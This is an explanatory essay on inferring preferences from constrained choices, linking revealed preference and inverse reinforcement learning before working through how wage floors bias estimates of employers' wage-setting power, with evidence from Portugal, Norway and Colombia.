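# Inferring preferences from constrained choices: does the bias in wage-floor estimates carry over to learning human values?

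## What behaviour reveals about preferences, and what a constraint hides

Economists have long tried to infer what people want from what they do, and since the late 1990s artificial intelligence researchers have tried to get machines to do the same. The inference becomes less reliable when something stops a person from responding as she otherwise would. Suppose an employee's contract fixes her week at 40 hours. Hourly pay in her trade rises by 10 per cent, and she would now like to work 42 hours, but her employer doesn't offer that. She keeps working 40 until she finds a firm with longer contracts, and then she leaves. Someone who studies her hours in the first job will conclude that pay doesn't affect how much she wants to work, while someone who studies resignations will see her change jobs after a modest pay rise and may conclude that small changes in pay matter to her a great deal.

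Her contract prevents her from responding to a change in pay by adjusting her hours, but she can still change employer. Economists call these ways of responding margins. They measure the size of a response as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by one per cent. If she could choose her hours, she would work 5 per cent more for 10 per cent more pay, an elasticity of 0.5, but an observer would measure an elasticity of zero inside her job. This kind of underestimate is called attenuation.

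A constraint binds when it changes what the agent does; otherwise it is slack. A slack constraint can start to bind even if its terms stay the same. The clause about hours in the employee's contract was slack at the old rate of pay, because the employee wanted to work 40 hours anyway, but the pay rise made it bind.

The target parameter is the quantity an observer wants to estimate. Here it is the 0.5, defined by what she would do without the constraint. The choice of target depends on the observer's purpose. The zero is more useful to a manager who only wants to predict her hours next month under the same contract, but an observer who wants to know what she values needs the 0.5. Labour economists who study employers' power over wages also need to know what would happen without the constraint. Their central quantity is the labour supply elasticity to the firm, the percentage by which a firm's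 workforce grows when it raises its wage by 1 per cent. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) gives the example of an elasticity of 2, at which a firm that cuts wages by 10 per cent loses 20 per cent of its staff. A low elasticity means strong wage-setting power, since most workers stay when the wage falls. A binding minimum wage may force such a firm to pay its workers everything they add to revenue, and the firm then looks powerless if judged by its wages alone. The paper treats this power as latent, because the firm still has it and might use it without the legal minimum.

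### The same inference in economics and in machine learning

In economics, the idea that choices reveal preferences goes back to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle that a consumer who picks one bundle of goods when another was available reveals that she prefers the first. Prices determine which bundles were available. If a shopper spends £10 on a basket with coffee when a basket with tea would have cost £9, she reveals a preference for the coffee basket. If she buys the tea basket the following week, when the coffee basket costs no more than the tea basket, she violates what Samuelson called the weak axiom of revealed preference, and no stable ranking of the two baskets can explain both purchases.

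Samuelson assumed that the economist could observe a consumer's whole demand function. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed what a finite list of purchases can establish. If the purchases do not contradict one another, either directly or through a chain of several baskets, then there is a utility function, which gives each basket a numerical score, under which every purchase was the best the consumer could afford. Usually many such functions fit. Afriat's theorem also implies that if any sensible utility function fits the list, so does a continuous one with diminishing returns. Purchases under ordinary budgets can therefore never show that the consumer's real utility function lacks those properties.

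A budget is a constraint, and for most shoppers a binding one. It does not distort the inference, because the economist knows about it and includes it in the problem. A choice made without any limit would provide little evidence about trade-offs. Limits that the economist leaves out do distort the inference. For example, if the shop had run out of tea, buying coffee is no evidence of which the shopper likes better.

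In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a reward function, and the machine searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The reward function is a numerical measure of what the machine should achieve, and good ones are hard to write. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to infer the reward function from behaviour that an observer takes to be optimal. In each state, the agent chooses among the available actions, and each action has a set of probabilities for which state comes next. The observer knows the states, actions and probabilities, and sees which actions the agent takes, but does not know the reward function.

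Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and revealed preference make the same inference, with reward in IRL playing the role of utility. Both start from behaviour, add a model of how the agent chooses, and infer what the agent wants. The result depends heavily on the model of choice. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that she plans well apart from random slips cannot tell that she misjudged the time and wanted to finish sooner. Assuming nothing about how she plans is worse, because any reward could then fit her behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeat a one-line proof of this by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Whatever reward is proposed, the agent's way of planning might be one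 that produces the observed behaviour under every reward, and no amount of data rules this out. A less artificial example is that an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises its negative.

### Boltzmann choice

The model that most IRL researchers adopt lets the agent make mistakes, but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In Boltzmann choice, which economists call logit, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

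P(a) = exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u(b)), where the sum runs over every option b, including a.

Suppose that moving to a new employer has utility 1 for the employee and staying has utility 0. The exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so she moves with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73 per cent. An observer who sees many such decisions can run the calculation backwards. The odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which is the difference in utility. The observer can recover only the difference, because utilities of 11 and 10 would also have given 73 per cent.

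When decisions have lasting effects, the same formula applies, but u(a) becomes the action's immediate reward plus the value, discounted for delay, of the situations it leads to.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that econometricians and machine-learning researchers have been using this model under two descriptions. In econometrics, a person always takes the option that is best for her, but part of her utility is a random shock that nobody else sees. In machine learning, the agent randomises on purpose because it earns a bonus for spreading out its choices. If the shocks and the bonus are on matching scales, both descriptions lead to the formula above and to the same behaviour in every state, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them. Theorems that econometricians have proved about what such choices can reveal therefore also hold for IRL.

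### Why more data may not help

An estimate can be poor because the observer has seen too few choices, or because choices of that kind could never settle the question. Econometricians call the second problem one of identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) first asks what unlimited data of a given type would reveal, and then whether that knowledge, together with the model, leaves only one possible value for the parameter. If two values remain, no statistical technique can choose between them. Lewbel gives an early example from 1915, when the economist Philip Wright noticed that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards, as demand curves should not, because it was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More years of the same price and quantity data would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise without revealing the demand curve.

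IRL has both problems, but there has been good progress on the first. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that, for one large class of rewards, the squared error of the estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times the data leaves about a tenth of it. However, the paper's measure of error weights each possible change in the reward by how much it affects behaviour, so the guarantee does not cover changes that leave behaviour the same.

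There are always such changes. A large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy and treated as the key difficulty of their paper. A reward of zero everywhere is in the set because it makes every action equally good. Multiplying a reward by five also leaves the best action unchanged. Under Boltzmann choice, an observer who knows how noisy the agent is can detect both changes. A zero reward would make the agent choose evenly among its options, and a utility gap of 5 instead of 1 would raise the probability of choosing the better option from 73 per cent to more than 99.

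The remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns every state a score of any size. In each period, it adds the score of the agent's current state to the reward and subtracts the score of the next state, discounted by one period. The next period's reward adds back the score that was subtracted, and the two amounts are equal after discounting. The changes therefore cancel along any path, except for the score of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

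Suppose someone who is indifferent to city life starts out in a city and discounts each year by a tenth. Shaping gives the city a score of 10 and the country a score of 0. If she stays, she receives 10 and loses 9 each year, and a net 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today. If she leaves at once, she receives 10 in the first year and nothing afterwards, which is also worth 10. The altered reward looks like a strong preference about cities, but it produces the same behaviour as indifference.

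Two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann behaviour in a given environment exactly when they differ by a potential shaping of this kind, so choices identify the reward only up to that shaping. Kang sets out this theorem, which Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved for the econometric model in 2002 and Haoyang Cao and colleagues gave for the machine-learning model in 2021. Econometricians usually resolve the remaining ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action has a known value, such as zero, in every state. In John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is assumed to be known.

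Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it rules out no pattern of preference. That is right for behaviour in the original environment, but the anchor can give wrong predictions once the environment changes. The payments in the city example cancel only because each action leads where the observer thought it led. Suppose the trains stop, so that a person who chooses to leave stays in the city anyway. If the observer has recorded the shaped reward as a payoff to actions, 10 for leaving and 1 for staying, it will predict that she chooses to leave every year. Under her real preferences, she would not care which action she took. Constraints raise the same problem because imposing or lifting one changes what actions lead to, and the target parameter concerns what the agent would do once the constraint was lifted.

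### What an ignored constraint adds

These limits apply even when nothing constrains the agent's choices. An observer who overlooks a binding constraint has a further problem, because their model of choice is false and a false model can still give a single precise answer. For example, an observer who estimates the elasticity of hours from the records of a thousand employees on 40-hour contracts will get zero, with almost no margin of error.

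Economists who distrust a correlation often use an instrument. Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2024) explain why in *Instrumental Variables with Unobserved Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects*. Firms that pay more may also be more pleasant places to work, so comparing wages with staff numbers mixes the effect of pay with the effect of pleasantness. An instrument is a third variable that changes pay (relevance), is unrelated to the unmeasured factors (exogeneity), and affects staff numbers only through pay (exclusion). A jump in foreign orders might work, because it gives the firm a reason to raise wages and recruit without making it a more pleasant place to work.

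This removes confusion about why pay changed, but it doesn't help when a person cannot respond. If a lottery gave pay rises to randomly chosen employees on fixed hours, the measured response of hours would still be zero. In *Wage-Setting Constraints and Firm Responses to Demand Shocks*, Bhuller, Delgado-Prieto and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about instruments for firms that face a wage floor. These firms' wages respond too little to shocks, so the usual method overestimates their labour supply elasticity.

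For those firms, the error has a definite sign. But the employee's two observers erred in opposite directions about the same woman under the same contract. One inferred that she was indifferent to pay, and the other that she was unusually sensitive to it. In which direction is the inferred preference wrong when an observer ignores the blocked response?

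## How a wage floor biases estimates of employers' wage-setting power

When a firm at the minimum wage wins more orders, it may hire more people without raising pay, because the floor already holds its wage above what it would otherwise pay. An economist who overlooks the floor concludes that slightly higher pay attracts many more workers, and so overestimates the labour supply elasticity to the firm. Bhuller and colleagues derive the size of this overestimate. In their model, only some of the firms at the floor contribute to it.

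Each firm in the model chooses the wage and number of workers that maximize its profit. It cannot employ more people than are willing to work for it at that wage, and it cannot pay less than the floor. The number of willing workers is proportional to W^η, where W is the wage and η (eta) is the elasticity of labour supply to the firm.

The parameter η describes workers' preferences, although economists estimate it from firms' behavior. In the model, each worker takes the job she likes best, given the wages on offer and her private taste for each workplace. The probability that she picks a particular firm follows the Boltzmann formula, with a utility equal to η times the logarithm of the wage, plus a term for the firm's other attractions. A low η means most workers have reasons other than pay to prefer the employer they chose.

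Suppose η is 5 and a firm employs 100 people at £10 an hour. To attract one more, it has to raise everyone's pay by about 0.2 per cent, or 2p. The new worker therefore costs £10.02 plus £2 for the other hundred, or about £12 an hour. The firm stops hiring when the last worker adds only £12 an hour to its revenue, an amount economists call the marginal revenue product of labour. So it pays £10 to a worker who adds £12. The ratio of the two is the markdown, which equals η/(η+1), here five sixths. The markdown gets close to 1 as η grows, because a firm with very mobile workers can hire more of them without a noticeable pay rise.

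### Three kinds of firm

Now suppose the law sets a floor of £10 and 100 people would work for a certain firm at that wage. What the firm does depends on how much revenue the hundredth worker would add. The figures below assume that 1 per cent more staff produce 0.7 per cent more output. This 0.7 is the output elasticity of labour, α (alpha), and a technology with the same α at every size of firm is called Cobb-Douglas. Each extra 1 per cent of staff then lowers the marginal revenue product by 0.3 per cent.

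If the hundredth worker would add £13, the firm gains by hiring beyond 100, since one more worker costs only £12. It raises its wage above the floor to £10.33 and employs 117 workers. This firm is unconstrained by the floor.

If the hundredth worker would add £11, she is worth hiring at £10. To attract a 101st, the firm would have to raise everyone's pay, so that worker would cost £12 and add less than that. The firm therefore hires exactly 100 people at £10. Bhuller and colleagues call such a firm supply-constrained, because the number of willing workers sets its size. Without the floor, it would have hired 84 people at £9.66. The floor raises employment here because, up to the hundredth worker, hiring one more no longer pushes up the pay of the rest.

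If the hundredth worker would add only £9, the firm would lose money by hiring her at the £10 floor. It stops at 70 people, when the last one adds £10. The firm is called demand-constrained because more people want the job than it will hire. Without the floor, it would have employed 56 people at £8.91, so the floor still creates jobs here. The floor destroys jobs only at firms where workers add even less. If the hundredth worker would add £7, for example, the firm employs 30 people with the floor and would have employed 34 without it. Whether the floor creates or destroys jobs matters a great deal in debates about minimum wages, but Bhuller and colleagues point out that it has no effect on how a demand-constrained firm responds to a shock.

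The supply-constrained range runs from £10 to £12 in this example, and it is wider when employers have more power. If η were 2, it would run from £10 to £15, and under perfect competition it would disappear.

### What a rise in demand does

Suppose demand for each firm's product rises, so that its workers add 1 per cent more revenue. In the model, a rise in productivity has the same effect.

The unconstrained firm raises its wage to hire more people. Each 1 per cent rise in the wage brings in 5 per cent more workers, who lower the marginal revenue product by 1.5 per cent. The wage stays at five sixths of the marginal revenue product, so the two must rise by the same percentage. If the wage rises by w per cent, then w = 1 − 1.5w, so w = 0.4. The wage therefore rises by 0.4 per cent and employment by 2 per cent, and the ratio of the employment rise to the wage rise is 5, which equals η.

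At the supply-constrained firm, the hundredth worker now adds £11.11 instead of £11. That is still between £10 and £12, so the firm changes neither its wage nor its staff and keeps the extra revenue as profit.

Bassier and Budlender (2025), in *When do employers share?*, found this pattern in South African administrative data. They looked for the kink at which wages begin to rise with a firm's productivity, and followed firms through shocks to their own business and to trade. Where the minimum wage was binding, productivity gains raised revenue but not wages or employment. A demand-constrained firm would have hired, so most of these firms were probably supply-constrained. Bhuller and colleagues caution that the kink's threshold depends on each firm's technology and how attractive it is to work for, so finding it by comparing firms takes strong assumptions about how those things vary. Bassier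 and Budlender's two approaches agree, however, which makes the finding less likely to be an artifact of one method. In their structural model, employment subsidies are much less effective as a result, because they make each worker more valuable to firms that already hire everyone willing to work at the wage floor.

The demand-constrained firm keeps paying £10 and hires until the last worker again adds £10. The shock raised the marginal revenue product by 1 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra staff lowers it by 0.3 per cent, so the firm hires 3.33 per cent more workers. The unconstrained firm hires only 2 per cent more, because the demand-constrained firm can hire people who already wanted to work there at £10.

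### From responses to an estimate

To estimate η, economists usually compare firms that received a demand shock with firms that did not:

estimate of η = (extra employment growth in shocked firms) / (extra wage growth in shocked firms)

Bhuller and colleagues define their target parameter as the same ratio in a hypothetical economy whose wage floor is zero. Every firm in that economy employs everyone willing to work at its wage, so the ratio equals η regardless of the firms' technology, and the target measures employers' latent power.

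The same shock also provides an estimate of the rent-sharing elasticity, the percentage by which a firm's wages rise when its value added rises by 1 per cent. Value added is revenue minus the cost of goods and services bought from other firms. Firms in the model buy nothing from each other, so their value added equals their revenue.

Suppose that 71 per cent of firms are unconstrained, 23 per cent supply-constrained and 6 per cent demand-constrained, which is close to what Bhuller and colleagues infer for Portugal. A 1 per cent shock then has these effects:

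| Kind of firm | Share of firms | Employment | Wage | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 71% | +2% | +0.4% | +2.4% |
| Supply-constrained | 23% | 0 | 0 | +1% |
| Demand-constrained | 6% | +3.33% | 0 | +3.33% |
| Average | 100% | +1.62% | +0.284% | +2.13% |

The estimate is 1.62/0.284, or 5.70, while the true value is 5. More firms would make the estimate more precise, but it would converge to 5.70.

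The general formula comes from the same division. Let u and d be the shares of unconstrained and demand-constrained firms, w the wage rise at unconstrained firms and h the rise in employment at demand-constrained firms. Supply-constrained firms add nothing to either average, so

estimate = (u × ηw + d × h) / (u × w) = η + (d/u) × (h/w).

If z_u and z_d are the sizes of the shock at unconstrained and demand-constrained firms, then w is z_u/(1 + η(1−α)) and h is z_d/(1−α). Substituting these gives the bias:

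estimate − η = (d/u) × (1 + η(1−α))/(1−α) × (z_d/z_u).

In the example, this is (0.06/0.71) × (2.5/0.3) × 1, or 0.70. The bias is proportional to the ratio of demand-constrained to unconstrained firms. It also grows with α, because a firm whose returns diminish more slowly hires more people before the last one adds only £10. If α were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the estimate would be 6.27.

If no firm is demand-constrained, the bias is zero, however many firms the floor makes supply-constrained. Supply-constrained firms do not respond at all, so the average ratio depends only on firms whose responses give the correct η. Demand-constrained firms bias the estimate because they respond by hiring when they cannot respond through pay.

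An economist who already had a trustworthy value for η could also use the formula in reverse, working out from the gap between 5.70 and 5 that 6 per cent of firms are demand-constrained. This is useful because payroll records show whether a firm pays the floor, but not whether more people want to work there than it employs.

### How much power the error hides

With an elasticity of 5, workers receive 83.3p of each pound that the last worker adds, while an estimate of 5.70 implies that they receive 85.1p. If employers lost all their wage-setting power and nothing else changed, wages would rise by 20 per cent with an elasticity of 5, but the estimate implies a rise of 17.5 per cent.

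The proportional error is larger where employers have more power. With η at 2 and everything else the same, the estimate would be 2.45. The absolute error falls from 0.70 to 0.45, but the proportional error rises from 14 per cent to 23 per cent. Workers would receive 66.7p in the pound, while the estimate would imply 71.0p.

Rent-sharing estimates err in the opposite direction. Without a floor, the wage bill in a Cobb-Douglas economy is a fixed share of revenue, so 1 per cent more revenue means a 1 per cent larger wage bill. Staff numbers rise by η per cent for every 1 per cent rise in wages, so the rent-sharing elasticity is 1/(1+η), or 0.167. The estimate from the table is 0.284/2.13, or 0.133. In an earlier version of the paper, Bhuller and colleagues give the attenuation factor, which equals the fraction of the total rise in value added that occurs at unconstrained firms and is 0.80 here.

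Supply-constrained firms do distort this estimate, since their value added rises but their wages do not. If the 29 per cent of firms at the floor were all supply-constrained, the estimate of η would be exactly right, but the rent-sharing estimate would still be only 0.142. Two economists with the same data could therefore infer different markdowns. In the original example, an economist using employment and wages would infer a markdown of 85.1p, while one using wages and value added would infer an elasticity of 6.5 and a markdown of 86.7p.

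A wage floor raises workers' share of their firm's revenue while making their pay less responsive to how well the firm does. In the model, wages make up 58 per cent of revenue at an unconstrained firm and 70 per cent at a demand-constrained one, with supply-constrained firms in between. A low rent-sharing elasticity therefore does not mean that workers at the floor get a small part of what their firm earns.

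### What the formula assumes

The exact size of the bias depends on Cobb-Douglas production, but the estimate would differ from η under other technologies too, because a demand-constrained firm would still expand without raising its wage. The rent-sharing target is more sensitive to the production function, because if α falls as a firm grows, firms have different rent-sharing elasticities and the target is a weighted average of them.

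The formula also assumes that the shock moves no firm from one regime to another, which is reasonable for a 1 per cent shock but not for a boom. At the demand-constrained firm described above, a 20 per cent shock would raise the value of the hundredth worker from £9 to £10.80. The firm would expand from 70 workers to 100 and become supply-constrained, still paying £10. The formula would miscalculate the expansion, but employment would still rise without a wage rise. A supply-constrained firm that becomes unconstrained does not create this problem, because its employment rises only as its wage attracts more people. Bhuller and colleagues conclude that regime changes complicate the formula but do not change the source of the error.

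The direction of the error also depends on whether the shock has the same sign at both kinds of firm. If a change in fashion helped the unconstrained firms by 1 per cent and hurt the demand-constrained ones by 1 per cent, the latter would cut staff without cutting pay, and the estimate would fall to 4.30. An economist who knew that some firms were demand-constrained would also need to know which firms the shock had helped before she could say whether her estimate was too high or too low.

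Finally, the simple version of the model gives every firm the same elasticity η and holds it fixed during the shock. The argument still holds for each firm if elasticities differ between firms, but it is harder to extend to an elasticity that changes with the wage or the mix of workers. Bhuller and colleagues expect floors to have similar effects in that case, though their derivations do not cover it.

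### Why a good instrument does not help

The calculation so far has assumed a shock that reaches firms at random. Such a shock is relevant and exogenous, but using it as an instrument for the wage still gives an estimate of 5.70.

The shock fails the exclusion condition, which requires it to affect employment only through the wage. The condition holds at unconstrained firms, because better business leads them to pay more and the higher pay brings in more workers. At demand-constrained firms, employment rises while the wage stays at £10. These firms account for 0.20 percentage points of the 1.62 per cent average rise in employment. The instrumental-variables calculation counts those 0.20 points as a response to wage increases at other firms.

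Any demand shock that reaches such firms has this flaw. One remedy that Bhuller and colleagues discuss is to use only firms that pay well above the floor, which works if those firms face the same elasticity as the rest.

Some economists instead estimate the inverse relationship, or how much wages rise when a shock makes firms hire more. In the example, the same error would lead them to estimate 0.284/1.62, or 0.175, when the correct answer is 0.2.

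*Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) discusses a meta-analysis in which Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen found a gap between direct estimates of the elasticity and those converted from inverse ones. Sokolova and Sorensen suggest that firms have considerable potential power that minimum wages, union contracts or norms of fairness stop them from fully using. The gap is smaller in studies with more credible designs, such as those that use demand shocks as instruments, so ordinary confounding probably explains part of it. Wage floors could explain some of the rest, because they suppress the wage responses that inverse estimates depend on.

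Bhuller and colleagues also describe this as a censoring problem. Data are censored when values beyond some limit are recorded as the limit itself, as when a thermometer that cannot go below zero reads zero on a colder day. Without the floor, the demand-constrained firm would have paid £8.91 before the shock and about £8.95 after it, but the payroll shows £10 both times.

Unlike a thermometer, which does not affect what it measures, the floor changes employment as well as wages. Suppose an economist recovered the wage that every firm would have paid without the floor, and these wages rose by 0.4 per cent at all firms. If she divided the recorded 1.62 per cent rise in employment by this figure, she would get 4.05 instead of the correct value of 5, so her correction would have turned an overestimate into an underestimate. To get 5, she would also have to replace the recorded employment changes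 with the 2 per cent rise that every firm would have made without the floor.

### When a union bargains with the firm

In many countries the limit on wages is not a single number. Bhuller and colleagues consider a firm that first commits itself to a number of workers and then negotiates their wage with a local union. The lowest wage that the union will accept is

κ × (revenue per worker) + (1 − κ) × floor,

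where κ (kappa) is the union's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. The floor might now be an industry-wide minimum or what the workers could earn elsewhere. The firm may still pay more than the negotiated wage in order to attract more people, and high-productivity firms with weak unions do.

Supply-constrained firms now respond to a demand shock, because higher demand raises revenue per worker, which raises the negotiated wage. The higher wage attracts more workers, whom the firms hire. The percentage rise in employment is η times the percentage rise in wages, as at an unconstrained firm, but both rises are smaller. If revenue per worker accounts for half of the negotiated wage, a 1 per cent shock raises wages at these firms by 0.29 per cent and employment by 1.43 per cent. With the same shares of firms as before, the estimate of η falls from 5.70 to 5.57.

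Demand-constrained firms still expand without raising pay, even though no rule fixes their wage. Such a firm hires until the last worker adds only £10 of revenue, which equals the wage floor. Under Cobb-Douglas production, revenue per worker is then £10/0.7, or £14.29, however strong demand is. With κ at 0.3, the union negotiates a wage of £11.29 both before and after the shock. If α falls as the firm grows, the negotiated wage rises with demand, but usually by much less than employment does.

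This firm pays £11.29 to a worker who adds £10 in revenue. It can still gain by hiring her, because an extra worker lowers revenue per worker, which lowers the wage the union can negotiate for everyone. Researchers have found wages above the marginal revenue product at a significant fraction of real firms. Standard models of employer power that leave out bargaining cannot explain this.

A stronger union also pushes more firms into the demand-constrained regime, which increases the bias. If the demand-constrained share rose from 6 to 9 per cent and the supply-constrained share fell from 23 to 20 per cent, the estimate would rise from 5.57 to 5.88, even though workers would be no more willing to change employers for higher pay.

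## Evidence from firms in Portugal, Norway and Colombia

Economists cannot count demand-constrained firms from payroll records, so Bhuller and colleagues looked at how firms respond to changes in demand. If wage floors matter, firms close to a floor should raise wages by less than other firms do when business improves. The researchers tested this in Portugal, Norway and Colombia, which have very different rules about pay.

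Portugal has a national minimum wage, and the share of workers earning it rose from 8 per cent in 2006 to 24 per cent in 2017. Industry agreements between unions and employers also set minimum rates for most workers, but about half of these rates are almost identical to the national minimum. Norway has no national minimum. Industry agreements cover around half of its private-sector workers, and local unions then bargain with individual firms for more. In Colombia, unions play little part in setting wages, but in 2023 the minimum wage was about 90 per cent of the average wage, the highest ratio in the OECD. About half of Colombian workers have informal jobs, where nobody enforces the minimum.

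The Portuguese and Norwegian data link employers' staff records to their accounts and exports. The Colombian data come from an annual survey of manufacturers, most of which have at least ten employees. The main analysis covers 74,194 Portuguese, 68,436 Norwegian and 9,569 Colombian firms, over periods that begin between 1997 and 2004 and end between 2017 and 2019.

The study classes a Portuguese or Colombian firm as constrained if its average wage before the shock was within 15 per cent of the national minimum. This covers 29 per cent of the Portuguese observations and 13 per cent of the Colombian ones. A Norwegian firm counts as constrained if an industry agreement covers it, which is also true of 29 per cent. Both rules are approximate. A Portuguese firm that pays 10 per cent above the minimum may be choosing its wage freely, and so may a covered Norwegian firm. Misclassifying such firms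 makes the constrained and unconstrained groups look more alike than they are.

Constrained firms are smaller than the others in Portugal and Colombia but larger in Norway. A typical covered firm in Norway has about 20 employees, and a typical uncovered one has about 8. If constrained firms respond the same way in all three countries, firm size is unlikely to be the reason.

### Two ways to find a demand shock

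The main test uses changes in firms' own value added. A firm counts as shocked if its value added grew by more than its industry's median that year, and the researchers compare its wages and employment over the next three years with those of slower-growing firms. Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler proposed this method in 2022. It works for any firm with accounts, including those that pay close to the minimum wage, but it assumes that the extra growth did not come from a change in how much people want to work there.

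Suppose a restaurant gets a kinder manager. More people want to work there, so it hires more staff at the same pay, and its value added grows because it can serve more customers. An economist who mistook this growth for a demand shock would conclude that workers are very responsive to pay. Shocked and unshocked firms in the study had similar trends well before the shock, but this similarity does not rule out a new manager arriving in the same year as the shock.

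The second test uses changes in foreign demand, which a kinder manager could not affect. For each exporter in Portugal and Norway, Bhuller and colleagues calculated how much demand for its products changed in the countries it sold to between 2006–07 and 2009–10, when the financial crisis disrupted trade. Only about a tenth of firms export enough to be in this sample, so the results are much less precise. The estimated labour supply elasticity is 2.39 in Portugal, with a standard error of 1.75, and 2.93 in Norway, with a standard error of 1.09. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For the same kind of exporters in the same years, the value-added method gives 3.98 in Portugal and 4.27 in Norway.

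Both export estimates are lower, as one would expect if some of the value-added shocks came from kinder managers, although the differences are within the margin of error. The Colombian estimate is also lower. In a 2024 study that Bhuller and colleagues cite, Amodio and De Roux used the effect of exchange rates on exports and found an elasticity of 2.5, compared with 4.47 from the value-added method. They studied only exporters and included temporary workers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The value-added method may therefore overstate the level of the elasticity. It can still show whether constrained firms respond differently from unconstrained ones, provided that changes in firms' appeal to workers are about equally common in both groups.

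### Smaller pay rises, but not always more hiring

The table shows the average effects over the three years after a value-added shock. The first three columns of figures are differences in logarithms, so 0.02 means about 2 per cent and 0.155 about 17 per cent. The elasticities are ratios of these effects, calculated as in the previous section. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Firms | Employment | Wage | Value added | Labour supply elasticity | Rent-sharing elasticity |
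|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, constrained | 0.147 | 0.020 | 0.288 | 7.43 (0.56) | 0.069 (0.005) |
| Portugal, unconstrained | 0.155 | 0.030 | 0.300 | 5.11 (0.22) | 0.101 (0.004) |
| Portugal, all | 0.155 | 0.027 | 0.297 | 5.84 (0.24) | 0.090 (0.003) |
| Norway, constrained | 0.172 | 0.032 | 0.252 | 5.29 (0.21) | 0.129 (0.005) |
| Norway, unconstrained | 0.152 | 0.055 | 0.262 | 2.78 (0.08) | 0.209 (0.005) |
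| Norway, all | 0.159 | 0.048 | 0.260 | 3.29 (0.08) | 0.186 (0.004) |
| Colombia, constrained | 0.107 | 0.018 | 0.446 | 5.97 (2.77) | 0.040 (0.017) |
| Colombia, unconstrained | 0.129 | 0.029 | 0.371 | 4.47 (0.64) | 0.077 (0.010) |
| Colombia, all | 0.124 | 0.028 | 0.387 | 4.47 (0.63) | 0.072 (0.009) |

In all three countries, constrained firms raise wages less than unconstrained ones. The differences in Portugal and Norway are far too large to be due to chance, but the Colombian difference could be. The elasticity for constrained Colombian firms could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 11.5, a range that includes every other elasticity in that column.

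Constrained firms also hire more in Norway, but slightly less in Portugal and Colombia, where neither difference is statistically clear. Constrained firms' higher elasticities in those two countries therefore come entirely from smaller pay rises. If constrained Portuguese firms had hired as many extra people as the unconstrained ones, their estimated elasticity would have been 7.8 instead of 7.43. In Norway, the smaller pay rise alone would have lifted the estimate from 2.78 to 4.70, and the extra hiring raises it to 5.29.

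Equal hiring is consistent with the model of wage floors, because a floor has opposite effects on the two kinds of firm it binds. In the earlier example of a 1 per cent shock, demand-constrained firms hired 3.33 per cent more people and supply-constrained firms did not add any. In a group with three demand-constrained firms for every two supply-constrained ones, employment grows by 2 per cent on average, as it would without the floor.

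In the model, a firm held at a fixed floor does not raise pay at all after a small shock, yet the firms classed as constrained in Portugal raise pay by about two thirds as much as the others. Many of them are probably not at the floor. When Bhuller and colleagues classed only firms closer to the minimum as constrained, the wage response shrank further. They also found that the floors in industry agreements do not move when a firm's own business improves.

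The wage figures for Portugal and Norway cover only people who stayed with the firm for at least seven years around the shock, so that a change in who works there isn't mistaken for a change in pay. The Colombian survey does not follow individuals, so its wage and employment figures are for permanent staff. None of these figures isolates what firms offer new recruits. If a firm attracted people by paying newcomers more than existing staff, these figures would understate its wage response.

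Norwegian firms with strong local unions show a larger version of the same pattern. Among covered firms, those with above-median union membership have an estimated labour supply elasticity of 6.59 and a rent-sharing elasticity of 0.098, compared with 4.46 and 0.161 for those with lower membership. The more unionised firms pay about 5 per cent more, but their pay responds less to changes in the firm's performance. This fits the prediction that a strong union pushes more firms into the demand-constrained regime. However, workers may be more likely to join unions at certain kinds of firm, so the comparison does not prove that unions caused the difference.

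### How large the overall bias is

Bhuller and colleagues treat the estimate for unconstrained firms as the correct one and compare it with the estimate for all firms, which most economists would report. In Portugal, 5.84 is 14 per cent higher than 5.11, and in Norway, 3.29 is 18 per cent higher than 2.78. In Colombia the two estimates are the same. The paper's text gives the largest bias as 14 per cent in one place and 15 per cent in another, but the table implies 18 per cent. Rent-sharing estimates are too low by 11 per cent in Portugal and Norway and by 6 per cent in Colombia.

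An economist who used the elasticity for all Norwegian firms would conclude that workers receive 76.7 per cent of what the last worker adds to revenue, but the elasticity for unconstrained firms implies 73.5 per cent. This error is noticeable but small compared with the difference between countries. Portugal's elasticity exceeds Norway's by 2.55 among all firms and by 2.33 among unconstrained ones. Wage floors, at least as the study measures them, therefore explain little of why Norwegian employers appear to have more power than Portuguese ones.

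Part of the Portuguese bias comes from pooling the two groups. The estimate for all firms also compares shocked firms in one group with unshocked firms in the other, so it is not an average of the two groups' responses. Averaging those responses by the groups' shares gives an elasticity of 5.60, which is only 10 per cent too high. The same calculation for Norway gives 3.27, so pooling makes almost no difference there.

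Bhuller and colleagues used their bias formula to estimate the share of firms that are demand-constrained from the gaps between 5.84 and 5.11 and between 3.29 and 2.78. The share is about 6 per cent in both Portugal and Norway. For Colombian manufacturers it is negligible. The calculation attributes the whole gap to demand-constrained firms, so these figures are not independent evidence that such firms exist.

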